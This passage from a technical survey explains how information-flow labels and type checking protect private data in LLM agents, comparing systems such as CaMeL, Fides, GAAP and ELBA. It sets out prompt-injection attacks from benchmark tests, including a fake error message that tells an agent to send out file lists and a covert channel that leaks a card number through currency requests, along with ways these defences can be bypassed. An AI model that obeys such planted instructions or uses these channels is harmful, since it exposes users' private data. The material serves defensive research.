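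Separate conversations keep labels from spreading so far. The program can send each booking email to a fresh conversation that returns only a price. The main model plans the work without reading the email, and handles the price as a sealed value that it can't read either. Willison calls this the dual-LLM pattern. In his version, the model that reads untrusted text has no tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets that model use tools, and checks each use against the labels of what the model has read.

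Separate conversations protect only results that don't depend on the private data. The total cost of the trip depends on the statement and on every email that supplied a price, so it gets all their labels no matter how the program divides the work.

### Checking a program before it runs

A compiler can do some of this checking before the program starts. In Keleusma, a label is part of a value's type. The compiler checks where labelled values go and then discards the labels, so they add nothing to the running time.

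Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, applies type checking to programs that a model writes. The developer and the model both write in Haskell, a language whose types show what code can do to the outside world. If the developer asks for code that returns a plain number, the compiler rejects any code that also reads a file or contacts a server. ELBA returns the error to the model, which tries again, much as in LACUNA.

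Their main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that fetches an entry gives it the type `Trusted Bib`, which the model's code cannot create any other way. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that type. The model's program can sort and filter the entries, but it won't compile if it includes code that writes a made-up entry to the bibliography.

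This type guarantees where each entry came from but not why the program chose it. For example, a similar type could ensure that requests for exchange rates contain only real currency codes. That would keep out a raw account number, but a component could still encode the number in its choice of currencies.

When labels depend on the data, ELBA handles them while the program is running. It uses LIO, an established Haskell library that keeps a current label for each computation. Reading an untrusted web page makes the computation untrusted, and if the program then tries to write somewhere that requires trusted data, LIO stops it with an error. The compiler makes sure beforehand that the model's program can't bypass LIO. A program can call the model again for more code, but that code has to obey the same restrictions or stricter ones.

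The trip-budget program needs checking both before and while it runs. A compiler examines every branch and can reject a program before it has changed anything. But the permitted readers of a booking email depend on who sent it, which nobody knows until the host opens the mailbox. Tracking the data during the run can take the sender into account, though it sometimes stops a program halfway through its work.

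Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on simulated tasks in the workplace chat service Slack, using the AgentDojo benchmark. All four models resisted all 105 attacks even without label checks, so the standard test couldn't show whether the checks helped. The team then simulated attacks that always fool the model, by replacing its instructions with the attacker's text whenever it read an attack. Between 16 and 42 per cent of 735 such attacks succeeded without label checks, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. The team reviewed by hand the 29 of 2,940 runs that AgentDojo had scored as breaches, and concluded that all 29 were scoring errors.

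The checks also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, the models completed 40 to 48 per cent of their tasks with the checks on, compared with 67 to 76 per cent with them off.

### What the LLMbda calculus proves

ELBA relies on guarantees that others had already established for Haskell and LIO. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language, the LLMbda calculus, and proved noninterference for every program in it, including programs that request code from a model and then run it. Each value and each conversation with a model has a label. Code from the model runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code written after the model reads a hostile email can't produce a trusted result by itself.

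The definition has to allow for chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. If the user's bank statement changes but nothing public does, every message an outsider might see must be as likely as before. This holds exactly for programs that always finish. For other programs, they prove the bound

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

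Δ measures how much the outsider's view differs between the two statements, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (completely different). The program fails to finish with probability d₁ with one statement and d₂ with the other. If these are 2 and 4 per cent, Δ is at most 0.03.

The proof uses an imaginary version of the program that skips each computation as soon as it becomes private and substitutes an empty value. This version behaves the same for both statements because it never uses their contents. It also produces each public outcome at least as often as the real program does. Its probability for each outcome is therefore an upper bound for both real runs, which limits how far apart their probabilities can be.

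The proofs were checked in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. The LLMbda interpreter is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software that calls the model. The guarantee holds even if the model misbehaves, provided a developer labels the data sources correctly and puts a check at every point where data can leave the program. It covers what a program outputs but not how long it takes, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

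Strict labels block some reasonable requests. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill from a file, the amount comes from untrusted data, but a payment requires trusted data. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` command that marks a value as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value can't expose a secret. But it can let an attacker influence an action, so a careless program could use it to bypass the trust checks.

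The test agent, Randori, decides what to endorse before it reads any outside data. In AgentDojo's banking tests, which covered 16 tasks and three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Two thirds of the attacks needed tools or files that the agent's plan would never use, so 2 out of the remaining 423 is a fairer measure of the label checks.

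Without attacks, Randori completed 65 to 75 per cent of the tasks. Removing the `endorse` command from two of the models lowered the completion rate by 10 to 13 percentage points, though the size of that drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

### Komoroske's contextual flow control

Komoroske proposes attaching rules to data instead of to apps, an idea he calls contextual flow control. *New laws of physics for software* (2024), an entry in his weekly notes, Bits and Bobs, describes software split into separate modules, with a system that tracks all the data passing between them. It compares this to "type checking for privacy policies". A program that passes the check has no data flows that violate the user's privacy goals, and a model can keep correcting a program until it passes.

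For the trip budget, the user might set a rule that her bank statements may go only to her screen. The rule would still apply if someone updated the charting component or if she opened the statements in another program, and she wouldn't have to decide whether to trust the author of either. Komoroske (2026), in *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, imagines "viral policies", under which combined data takes on the most restrictive rules of its sources, essentially as in Denning's join.

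The word "contextual" comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information moving in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Whether a transfer is appropriate depends on the people involved, the type of information and the terms on which they shared it.

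Komoroske's 2024 note sums up Nissenbaum's theory as "My data is used in line with my interest and intent". That summary lets the user's wishes decide, whereas Nissenbaum's norms are social and also protect other people. For example, a booking email in the user's mailbox might contain her friend's passport number. The user may not mind releasing it, but her friend probably would. A label naming the friend as the number's owner could represent her interest, provided the system knew the number was the friend's.

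A list of readers also can't restrict what the data is used for. It can let an accountant see the statement but can't limit its use to a tax return. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) report progress on enforcing norms that restrict information flows and on explaining how a context's purpose justifies those norms. They say more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. The theory is therefore not yet complete enough for a designer to turn all of it into labels.

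Komoroske's notes present contextual flow control as a proposal, without code or a detailed specification. In February 2026 he introduced viral policies with the words "Imagine a system". His company, Common Tools, which Every describes as a public benefit corporation building a new way for people to interact with AI, may have working software that the notes don't describe.

Other groups have built parts of what he proposes. *Styx* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines policies that stay attached to data with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. It is for organisations that want to pool data, for example to train AI, but don't trust one another.

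GitHub's tool server can already label its results. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, there are labels for files, issues and other material, and a separate service enforces them. The Copilot experiment checks these labels, but users have to switch it on, and it covers only some of GitHub's tools. Microsoft has also built label checks into Agent Framework, its software for building agents.

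Komoroske doubts that anyone can add such protection to existing software and expects developers to write new programs instead. Microsoft is nevertheless trying to add it with an open-source gateway, which sits between an agent and tools that don't support labels and attaches labels to the tools' results. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of the results, write a function that labels them and choose a policy. Someone would have to do this for the trip-budget user's bank and mail provider before she could rely on the gateway.

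## How well do data-tracking systems work when tested?

Labels protect private data only if the system attaches the right ones and nothing removes them. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that track labels for AI agents and have tested them against planted instructions. CaMeL and Fides rely on the model until it reads something an outsider wrote. GAAP, by Stanley and colleagues, is designed for a model that may be hostile from the start. These systems don't look inside the third-party tools an agent calls, but researchers at Brown University have built a prototype that does.

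### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, follows Willison's dual-LLM pattern. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program in a modified version of Python. When the program needs a fact from an email or other outside text, it calls the reading model, which has no tools. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks data labels through it and checks each disclosure against a policy fixed in advance.

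For the trip budget, the planning model would write steps that fetch the March statement, use the reading model to extract the price from each booking email and add up the results. An instruction hidden in a hotel's email could make the reading model return a false price. But it couldn't add a step that sends the statement somewhere, because the planning model finishes the program before either model receives the email.

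CaMeL therefore depends on a trustworthy request and on a planning model that carries it out correctly. Stanley and colleagues object that an attacker may have tampered with the request, and that CaMeL can't guarantee the privacy of anything the user types into the request, such as a passport number.

The plan also has to anticipate every step. If a user asks an agent to do today's tasks from her to-do list, the agent can't know the steps before opening the list. Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed fewer tasks than GAAP even on AgentDojo, where the requests usually spell out what to do. They ran CaMeL with the older GPT-5 because it did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. AgentDyn is a set of 60 tasks that often need unexpected steps, and its makers report that CaMeL completed none of them.

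CaMeL's own paper reports only one successful attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, but AgentDojo isn't designed to test for the leaks through branches and retries that Garby and colleagues found.

### Fides hides what the model shouldn't read

Fides, a system from Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks the model to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The model first calls the tool that reads the emails. If their text entered the conversation, everything the model did afterwards would count as untrusted, so Fides stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

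The main model then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable, and Fides stores the summary in another variable. The main model then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the second variable. The policy requires the decision to send and the choice of recipient to come from trusted text, but allows the message itself to be untrusted. Fides hides a value only if its label is stricter than the conversation's, so the main model can still use ordinary results to plan.

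Sometimes the main model needs information from the hidden text. Fides can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and record that form in the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer based on a stranger's email, because the stranger controls only one bit of information, but block free text from the same email.

Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when its policies were on. When policies were off, realistic attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including Fides, so the protection comes from the policies. The hidden variables let the agent finish more tasks without violating the policies. With policies on, Fides completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. With policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. Both models date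 from 2024, and a newer one might perform better.

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Take two versions of the user's data, d₁ and d₂, that look the same to an outsider. Run the agent on d₁ and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls it makes. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to the outsider.

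Because g is the same on both sides, the definition compares only what those particular calls would do with each version of the data. It doesn't cover the case where the agent would have made different calls on d₂, so it permits implicit flows. For example, an agent may post "done" in one of two public channels depending on the user's bank balance. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would essentially require forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

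Fides also treats the user's messages, the models and the descriptions of tools as trusted. It is therefore not designed to stop the attack on IsolateGPT, in which a hostile app's description changed the model's plan. The model's mistakes can also release private data. A policy may allow any release while the conversation contains only trusted text, on the assumption that the user intended it. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works this way, so it does not block a message if the model picks the wrong channel in a trusted conversation.

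### Checking in for a flight with GAAP

Suppose the trip-budget user asks an assistant protected by GAAP to check her in for a flight. GAAP treats her request as public, so she shouldn't type her date of birth into it. Instead, GAAP gives the model a list of the private items it holds, by name only, and the model writes a plan that refers to those names. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
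1  look up "date of birth"
2  look up "rewards number"
3  airline.check_in(result 1, result 2)
4  if result 3 is "success" go to 5, otherwise go to 6
5  tell the user "You are checked in"
6  tell the user "Check-in failed"
```

GAAP's interpreter runs the plan. In step 1, it fetches the date of birth from the private-data store and labels it with the item's name. The model doesn't see the date and can't attach the wrong label to it. If the store has no rewards number, GAAP asks the user for one. An optional assistant can search her files and suggest a value for her to confirm, but she then has to let the model's provider see the matching files.

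Before step 3, GAAP uses annotations, which are short descriptions of how each tool handles data, to work out who would receive the data. The annotation for an email tool, for example, identifies the recipient from the "to" field. GAAP then checks its permission store for entries that allow the airline to have her date of birth and rewards number. If it finds none, it pauses and asks her. It saves her answer so it doesn't have to ask again on her next flight with that airline, but she can also allow a disclosure just once.

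Step 4 branches on the airline's reply, so GAAP applies the reply's labels to both steps 5 and 6, even though only one of them runs. Labelling the skipped step should defeat the two-variable trick that gets past trackers that follow only executed code. If GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with a labelled error value, so an outsider can't learn anything from whether the plan stops.

Once the airline has the data, GAAP records the disclosure in a log. If the user later asks the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP uses the log to label the confirmation with every item the airline could repeat, then asks the user whether the friend may have those items. Without the log, GAAP would treat the confirmation as one opaque document, and the user would have to remember what might be in it. GAAP assumes that a service may return everything it has received unless an annotation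 shortens the list, for instance by stating that the service never returns a password.

Unlike CaMeL, GAAP also lets the model look at some results and write a new plan. The model's provider counts as an outside party, so the model can see a private item only if the user permits it. Every call in the new plan carries the labels of the private items the model saw.

### Attacks, completed tasks and costs

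Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks with access to 48 tools. The tasks included ordering food, filling in part of a company tax form and emailing a teacher's feedback scores. The researchers adapted 14 of the tasks from other sources and wrote the other six.

The evaluation included seven attacks on every task. One replaced a file's contents with a fake error message that told the agent to send a list of the user's files to an outside address. Another told the agent to call one tool if the user had diabetes and another if she didn't, so anyone who could see which tool it called would learn the diagnosis. A third told the agent to use the user's social security number wherever it needed her phone number.

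None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP, but all seven succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks when a second model judged the agent's tool calls, and five did against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task. Both of these defenses did poorly against the diabetes and phone-number attacks, where the tool calls looked like a normal part of the task.

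Seven attacks on 20 tasks make 140 combinations, but many had no chance of working, such as a fake coupon in a task with no purchase. Based on the researchers' estimates, about 64 were real tests. Even if those were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 64 would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 5 per cent. None of the attacks involved a wrong annotation or a user who approved the wrong request, which are more obvious ways to get past GAAP. GAAP's design is a stronger argument for it than these tests, which mainly show that the software follows the design.

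GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10 per cent worse on AgentDyn. On the two benchmarks, about 4 per cent of tasks failed because of how GAAP plans. In one failed task, the plan had the reading model find the latest email about a password reset, but the instructions didn't mention suspicious senders. The reading model chose a message from an unsafe address, and the plan used that address without checking it. In another, the plan did not allow a second payment attempt, so the agent stopped when the shop required a one-time code and a retry.

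The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results assume that the user approves every disclosure. They measure how well a model performs under GAAP's planning, but leave out tasks that would fail because the user refused a request. Such refusals can matter a great deal, as ELBA's label checks showed. The 20-task suite is better evidence here because the researchers enforced permissions in it. GAAP did not cause any task in the suite to fail by attaching too many labels, but the suite is small.

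GAAP's protection is slow and fairly expensive. The table covers all 157 tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Its last column shows a variant of GAAP whose plans are in ordinary Python.

| | Unprotected agent | GAAP | GAAP with Python plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds | 382 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $0.18 | $0.51 | $0.81 |

Most of the extra time and money goes into writing plans, including branches that never run. Three minutes may be acceptable for a flight check-in that the user can leave running, but she can't leave it if she has to keep answering GAAP's questions.

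An earlier version of the paper reported quite different figures. It tested GAAP with Python plans and GPT-5 against three attacks, none of which succeeded. GAAP completed 76.0 per cent of its own suite, compared with 81.0 per cent for the unprotected agent, and 64.6 per cent of AgentDojo, compared with 80.1 per cent. It took only 13 per cent longer than the unprotected agent and made 39 requests to the user across the suite. The current version has narrowed the gap on AgentDojo but is far slower than the unprotected agent. The new planning language doesn't explain the slowdown, because Python plans were even slower, but the model also changed between the versions.

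To measure the burden on users, Stanley and colleagues ran the 20 tasks and 80 variations that a model had written. GAAP made 1.5 requests per task, nearly half of them for permission to show data to the model. Conseca made 0.2, because its agent often decided for itself that a disclosure was safe. Without saved permissions, GAAP would have made 3.8 requests per task, and one task would have needed 57 instead of 7. Saved permissions would probably prevent fewer requests for someone whose tasks have less in common than these variations. The researchers answered the requests themselves, in advance where possible, so the test doesn't measure how well ordinary users would answer them.

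### What GAAP's guarantee depends on

Stanley and colleagues call GAAP's guarantee deterministic because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The guarantee covers only which outside parties receive which private items. A planted instruction could make the assistant cancel the user's flight instead of checking her in, and GAAP would allow it as long as the airline received no item she had withheld. The researchers suggest combining GAAP with a system that limits what untrusted text can make an agent do, as CaMeL and Fides try to.

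The permission store also doesn't record why the user allowed a disclosure. If she once let her friend have the March statement to settle a shared bill, a later attack could send the friend the same statement for another reason, and GAAP would allow it.

A wrong annotation can defeat the tracking without anyone noticing. If the airline's annotation states that the airline never returns passport numbers, but the confirmation contains one, GAAP will drop that label and omit the passport number from its question to the user about the friend. Stanley and colleagues report that annotating a service takes minutes, and envision a public library of annotations that anyone can inspect. GAAP treats services without annotations most strictly, which is safe but can produce useless questions, such as whether to share all the user's files with everyone the email service can reach.

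Doshi, Hong and colleagues are less optimistic about getting labels right. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), they find that existing systems often need laborious manual labelling or depend on unreliable inference. The Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting agents to tools, includes only a few optional hints about what a tool does, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted.

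In their main example, a user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. Her calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to her colleagues, even though no attacker is involved. A confidentiality label on the appointment would have prevented this, but someone has to decide that event details are private.

Doshi and colleagues propose that each tool server label what its tools can do, whether the data are confidential and whether the output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the system would ask the user. They tested rules based on these labels in a formal model by searching all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This result supports the rules but doesn't help with obtaining the labels, and the team has not yet built the system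 that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

Simple labels can also mark too much data as trusted. Microsoft reports that GitHub's tool server labels everything from a private repository as trusted. If a colleague had pasted a stranger's text into that repository, that text would be labeled as trusted too.

### Plans written to defeat the tracker

GAAP assumes that an attacker may control the model's output, including the plan. Its tracking therefore has to be correct for every plan the language permits, even one written to hide where data goes. This is very difficult in Python, because a program can build the name of a function while it runs, execute text as code or change what an ordinary operation does. Analyzing the program before it runs can miss data that moves in these ways.

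Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that developers built the existing Python trackers to find bugs, not for security, and that these trackers are incomplete or unsound. A tracker that catches most bugs can be very useful to programmers, but an attacker needs only one flow that it misses.

GAAP's own planning language is much smaller. Each instruction either calls a tool or compares two values to choose the next instruction, and it refers to earlier results by number. Stanley and colleagues say their tracking of this language is sound and complete. They argue this from the language's simplicity and don't give a proof like the one Garby and colleagues produced for LLMbda. The claim is plausible for such a small language, but it also requires the interpreter to have no serious bugs.

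They left the Python variant out of the attack tests because its privacy features are otherwise equivalent. But they also say that its tracking is incomplete, and a test with hostile Python plans could have shown how much this matters.

The small language also leaves most of the computation to tools. In the trip budget, tools would have to add up the payments and draw the chart, and GAAP tracks only what goes into a tool and what comes out. By default, it treats the output as something that may reveal anything in the input, which is safe. But it relies on the annotation to identify who receives the input. If the user lets a charting tool have her statement and the tool secretly sends the statement to the tool's author, GAAP records only that the charting tool received it.

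### Looking inside the tools

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to find out what a tool does by analysing its code. In their example, a tool saves a file and also sends the file's length to a statistics service, which its description doesn't mention. For someone working on confidential code, even sending the length may reveal too much.

An analyser follows each input through the tool's code to any function that reads or writes files or uses the network. It then summarises what it found, for instance that a file's contents can influence a network message. Before each call to the tool, the user's system compares the summary with a policy and refuses the call if they conflict.

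Used alone, this check would block too many useful tools. A tool that writes files usually receives the file's location only when it is called, so the analyser has to treat it as able to write anywhere. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that takes its rules from the user's system. One call can then write only to a project folder, while the next may be allowed to change a settings file elsewhere. The analyser also checks that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that the tool passes on the rules unchanged.

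The team tested a prototype on three recorded scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key. If it does, the system can hide that file and still publish the rest.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
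|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers chose the scenarios and gave the system the right policy for each step. The policy already reflected, for instance, whether the settings file contained a secret. The results show that the prototype can enforce a good policy in these cases, but they don't show that it could produce one for a new task.

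The design is also meant to catch mistakes by careless or confused developers, and isn't guaranteed to catch a developer who deliberately hides what a tool does. The prototype analyses only Rust, a language whose strict rules make a program's effects easier to find. Adam and colleagues expect Python and JavaScript to be significantly harder to analyse and to lead to more refusals of harmless calls. The analysis also can't follow data into shell commands, databases or web services. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the user needs proof that the server is running the code the analyser checked. The full design requires this proof, but the prototype doesn't include it.

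The trip budget's charting component should not need to write files or use the network. If the analyser could confirm that it does neither, any policy could allow it. But charting components are commonly written in JavaScript or Python, where the analysis is weakest. A sandbox with no network access would stop this one from sending anything out, and its code would not need to be analysed. The Brown approach would be more useful for a tool that needs some access, such as one that reads the bank statement and also contacts the exchange-rate service.

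## How much can leak through outputs that are allowed?

Even with a good sandbox and accurate labels, the trip-budget program has to release some private information. If it requests exchange rates one at a time, the rate service learns which currencies the user spent. If she sends her friend the cost of the trip, the friend learns a number that depends on every payment. Noninterference would forbid both releases, since it allows no private data to affect what an outsider sees. Somebody therefore has to authorise each release, which is called declassification. A hostile charting component can try to hide other information in the authorised output.

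### What a declassification policy has to specify

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the friend's copy of the budget, a policy covering all four might release only the total, and only at the user's request, through the host's own send function, after she has seen the figure.

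Leaving out one of these can undo the others. Suppose a shop's policy lets its software record up to four digits of a card number for each purchase. The policy limits what may be released but not who picks the digits. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that an attacker can get the whole number by asking for different digits at each purchase. A 16-digit number takes four purchases.

A policy that specifies only where the release happens is just as weak if the attacker writes the code. In this example, the user has agreed to release the sum of her payments:

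```
# The honest program
release(sum(payments))

# The same line after a hostile component has run
payments = [salary]
release(sum(payments))
```

The `release` line is the same in both versions, but the second sends out her salary. *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control* (Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld, 2018) describes a similar attack on an average, in which the attacker first overwrites everyone's value with one person's. JSFlow, a JavaScript interpreter that tracks labels, accepts the attack because it checks only where the release happens. It also accepts a program that releases a stored password instead of the result of checking a guess against it. Bastys and colleagues conclude that the policy for untrusted code should be kept separate from the code.

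One way to do this, called delimited release, defines the permitted result in terms of the data as they were before the program started. For the trip total, the condition is

for all s and t that differ only in private data:
if total(s) = total(t), then public(P(s)) = public(P(t))

where s and t are two possible starting states and P is the program. The salary trick fails this test, because two statements can have the same total but different salaries.

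Delimited release can let a program reveal private data when it has permission to release only a hash of that data. A hash is a fixed-length code that is hard to turn back into the original. If a program may release the hash of a user's account number, and no other number has the same hash, the definition also lets it release the number itself. This is because the definition considers only what an outsider could work out in principle, however long that would take.

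### Counting the leak in bits

A policy can also limit how much a program releases, which Sabelfeld and Sands treat as a coarser version of limiting what it releases. The usual unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an outsider can distinguish N different outcomes, then

leak ≤ log₂ N bits

Suppose the program may ask the exchange-rate service about any of 160 currencies. Each request can then carry at most log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits. A secret 16-digit number, with all values equally likely, holds log₂ 10¹⁶ ≈ 53 bits, so eight requests can leak the whole number.

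The component encodes the secret by numbering the currencies from 0 to 159 and writing the secret in base 160. The PIN 4271, for example, is 26 × 160 + 111, so the component requests currency 26 and then currency 111. Anyone who knows the scheme and can read the requests can recover the PIN. Five requests are enough for a real card number if the attacker can guess the six digits that identify the issuer. The attacker can calculate the final check digit, which leaves only nine digits to send.

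The destination is the same in all of these cases, but what the program may send there makes an enormous difference:

| What the program may choose | Possible requests | Most that one request can carry | Requests needed for a 16-digit secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the host fetches every rate | 1 | 0 bits | The secret cannot get out this way |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 54 |
| One of 160 currencies | 160 | 7.3 bits | 8 |
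| A currency and a date in March | 4,960 | 12.3 bits | 5 |
| One of ten million street addresses | 10,000,000 | 23.3 bits | 3 |
| 100 characters of letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 bits | 1 |

An allow-list that names only the exchange-rate service doesn't distinguish between these rows. The interface determines the maximum that can leak, so a host that wants to limit leaks has to control the form and number of requests as well as their destination.

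For example, the host could allow the trip budget three different currencies, collect the requests and send them in alphabetical order. There are 669,920 ways to choose three currencies from 160, so the requests can carry at most 19.4 bits. If the component controlled the order, they could carry 21.9 bits. Neither is enough to leak the 16-digit number in one run, but the limit has to cover all runs together, or the component can send the rest in later runs.

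Removing the choice of which rates to request works better. If the host downloads all 160 rates every morning, whether or not any program needs them, neither the content nor the timing of the requests reveals anything about the user's data. A month of daily rates is only 4,960 numbers, so the program can use the exact rate for each payment. This isn't possible for every service, because nobody can download the answer to every web search in advance, and a home computer may not have room for a map of every street.

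The same calculation applies to what the user sends her friend. A total in whole euros below 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Totals for each of the trip's 21 days, each below 10,000, carry up to 279 bits, enough for five 16-digit numbers. A chart saved as a 100-kilobyte image can hold 800,000 bits, and a component could hide a whole month's statement in colour changes too slight to notice. The host can avoid this by computing the daily totals itself and sending those numbers, leaving the friend's computer to draw the chart.

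The number of bits leaked doesn't measure the harm they do. One bit can reveal whether somebody has paid a cancer clinic, while the 17 bits of the trip total may be harmless. The bound is most useful for long secrets such as keys, account numbers and the text of messages.

### Untrusted functions with bounded results

*Local Personal Data Processing with Third Party Code and Bounded Leakage*, by Carpentier, Sandu Popa and Anciaux, applies such bounds to third-party programs that run on personal data. The data sits in a store that the user controls. A company sends its code to the store, and only the result goes back. In their example, an employer pays a bonus for cycling to work. The employer's function reads an employee's location records, one for each trip, and returns the number of trips by bike that month.

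The researchers assume the employer may be hostile. He wrote the function, chooses which trips it reads and can run it as often as he likes. He can't influence the employee's consent when she installs it. She has to trust the core of the data store, the sandbox around the function, and the processor's protected memory areas (enclaves), where the core and the sandbox run.

The core first limits the size of the result. A count of up to 60 trips fits in 6 bits. But the function can return 6 bits of a location record instead of the count, save its position, and return the next 6 bits on the next run. A 600-bit record would leak in full after 100 runs.

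Carpentier and colleagues combine three countermeasures. The core destroys the function's enclave after each run, so the function can't keep track of what it has already leaked. It could still leak a random piece of the record each time, and the employer would eventually collect them all, though more slowly. So the core also makes the function deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result. It blocks access to the clock and replaces true random numbers with numbers computed from the function's code and input, which still lets a function take a sample if it needs to.

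The employer can get around this by changing the input. If he asks about trips 1 to 10 and then 1 to 11, the function can leak a different piece of trip 1 each time. The core therefore runs a separate task on each trip, which returns one bit for "bike" or "not bike", and a final task counts the answers. The task for trip 1 receives no information about which other trips the employer selected, so its input and answer are the same every time, and further runs reveal nothing new about that trip.

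If each task instead handles a fixed group of k trips and returns b bits per trip, the bounds are

leak about one trip ≤ k × b bits
leak about all n trips ≤ n × b bits

however many times the employer runs the function. With one trip per task and one bit per answer, 60 records of 600 bits each can leak at most 60 bits out of 36,000. Larger groups need fewer tasks, but a hostile task can then spend all its answers on the one trip that interests the employer most.

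These bounds hold even if nobody reads the function, but they don't guarantee that it computes what it is supposed to. A hostile version could use its one bit to report whether a trip passed a particular clinic, and the employer could run it on one trip at a time to get a separate answer for each. Carpentier and colleagues don't limit the number of runs or the choice of trips, though they suggest both limits as further protection. If the employer has several functions, their leaks can add up, and an update that replaces the function would presumably start a new count.

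The method adds no noise, so an honest function's result stays exact, but it slows processing and limits the kinds of function that can be supported. The researchers warn that a simple implementation could be prohibitively slow with large data sets, because it may need a task for every record and has to process whole groups even when the employer selected one member. A companion paper, *Data Leakage Mitigation of User-Defined Functions on Secure Personal Data Management Systems*, reports a "reasonable performance overhead" for more practical strategies, tested on real data with Intel's enclave technology, SGX. *An Extensive and Secure Personal Data Management System Using SGX* (Carpentier, Thiant and colleagues, 2022) describes the overheads as moderate and cites figures below 40 per cent for other databases that run in enclaves. *Enabling secure data-driven applications* (Carpentier, Sandu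 Popa and Anciaux, 2024) later compared several ways of dividing up the work.

Extracting prices for the trip budget fits this design well. The host could give each booking email to a fresh task that returns only a price below 10,000, which takes 14 bits. Thirty emails could then leak at most 420 bits, however long the emails are. Removing duplicate bookings fits less well because it requires comparing emails. The method also excludes functions that return large sets of raw records, and its analysis doesn't cover functions that take extra instructions from the company on each run.

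Fetching exchange rates during the run is a harder problem. In an overview of the same project, Anciaux and Bouganim write that retrieving outside data while an application runs creates a new leakage channel that still needs a solution. The daily download solves this for exchange rates, but only because the whole table is small.

### When differential privacy helps

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, limits what a published statistic reveals about any one person by adding random noise. A calculation M is ε-differentially private if

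Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A small ε means that the published result would have been nearly as likely if that person's data had been different.

Suppose a travel magazine wants to know the average holiday spending of 10,000 people, with each person's spending capped at 5,000 euros. Changing one person's data can move the average by at most 50 cents. With ε = 0.5, the standard differential privacy method adds noise of about 1 euro, which hardly affects the answer. *Libertas* (2023) is a system that computes joint results across many people's personal data stores using multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without seeing one another's inputs. This protects the inputs during the calculation, and differential privacy can limit what the result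 reveals.

With only one person in the data set, changing her data can move the total by the full 5,000 euros, so the same method adds noise of about 10,000. The resulting trip budget would barely depend on what she spent. A weaker version could protect each payment instead of each person, but it would still need noise about as large as the biggest payment she wants to hide. Her friend needs the exact total to settle up. Carpentier and colleagues decided against differential privacy for similar reasons, since it doesn't work for every function and can hardly keep the results accurate.

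Differential privacy is therefore useful if the user contributes her spending to a survey, but not for her own budget or a message to one friend. Trusted software has to cap the survey values and add the noise, because a hostile component could leave the noise out. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated surveys. Ten results with an ε of 0.5 each can have a combined ε of 5, which allows some outcomes to be almost 150 times as likely with one person's data as with another's.

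### Timing and early stops

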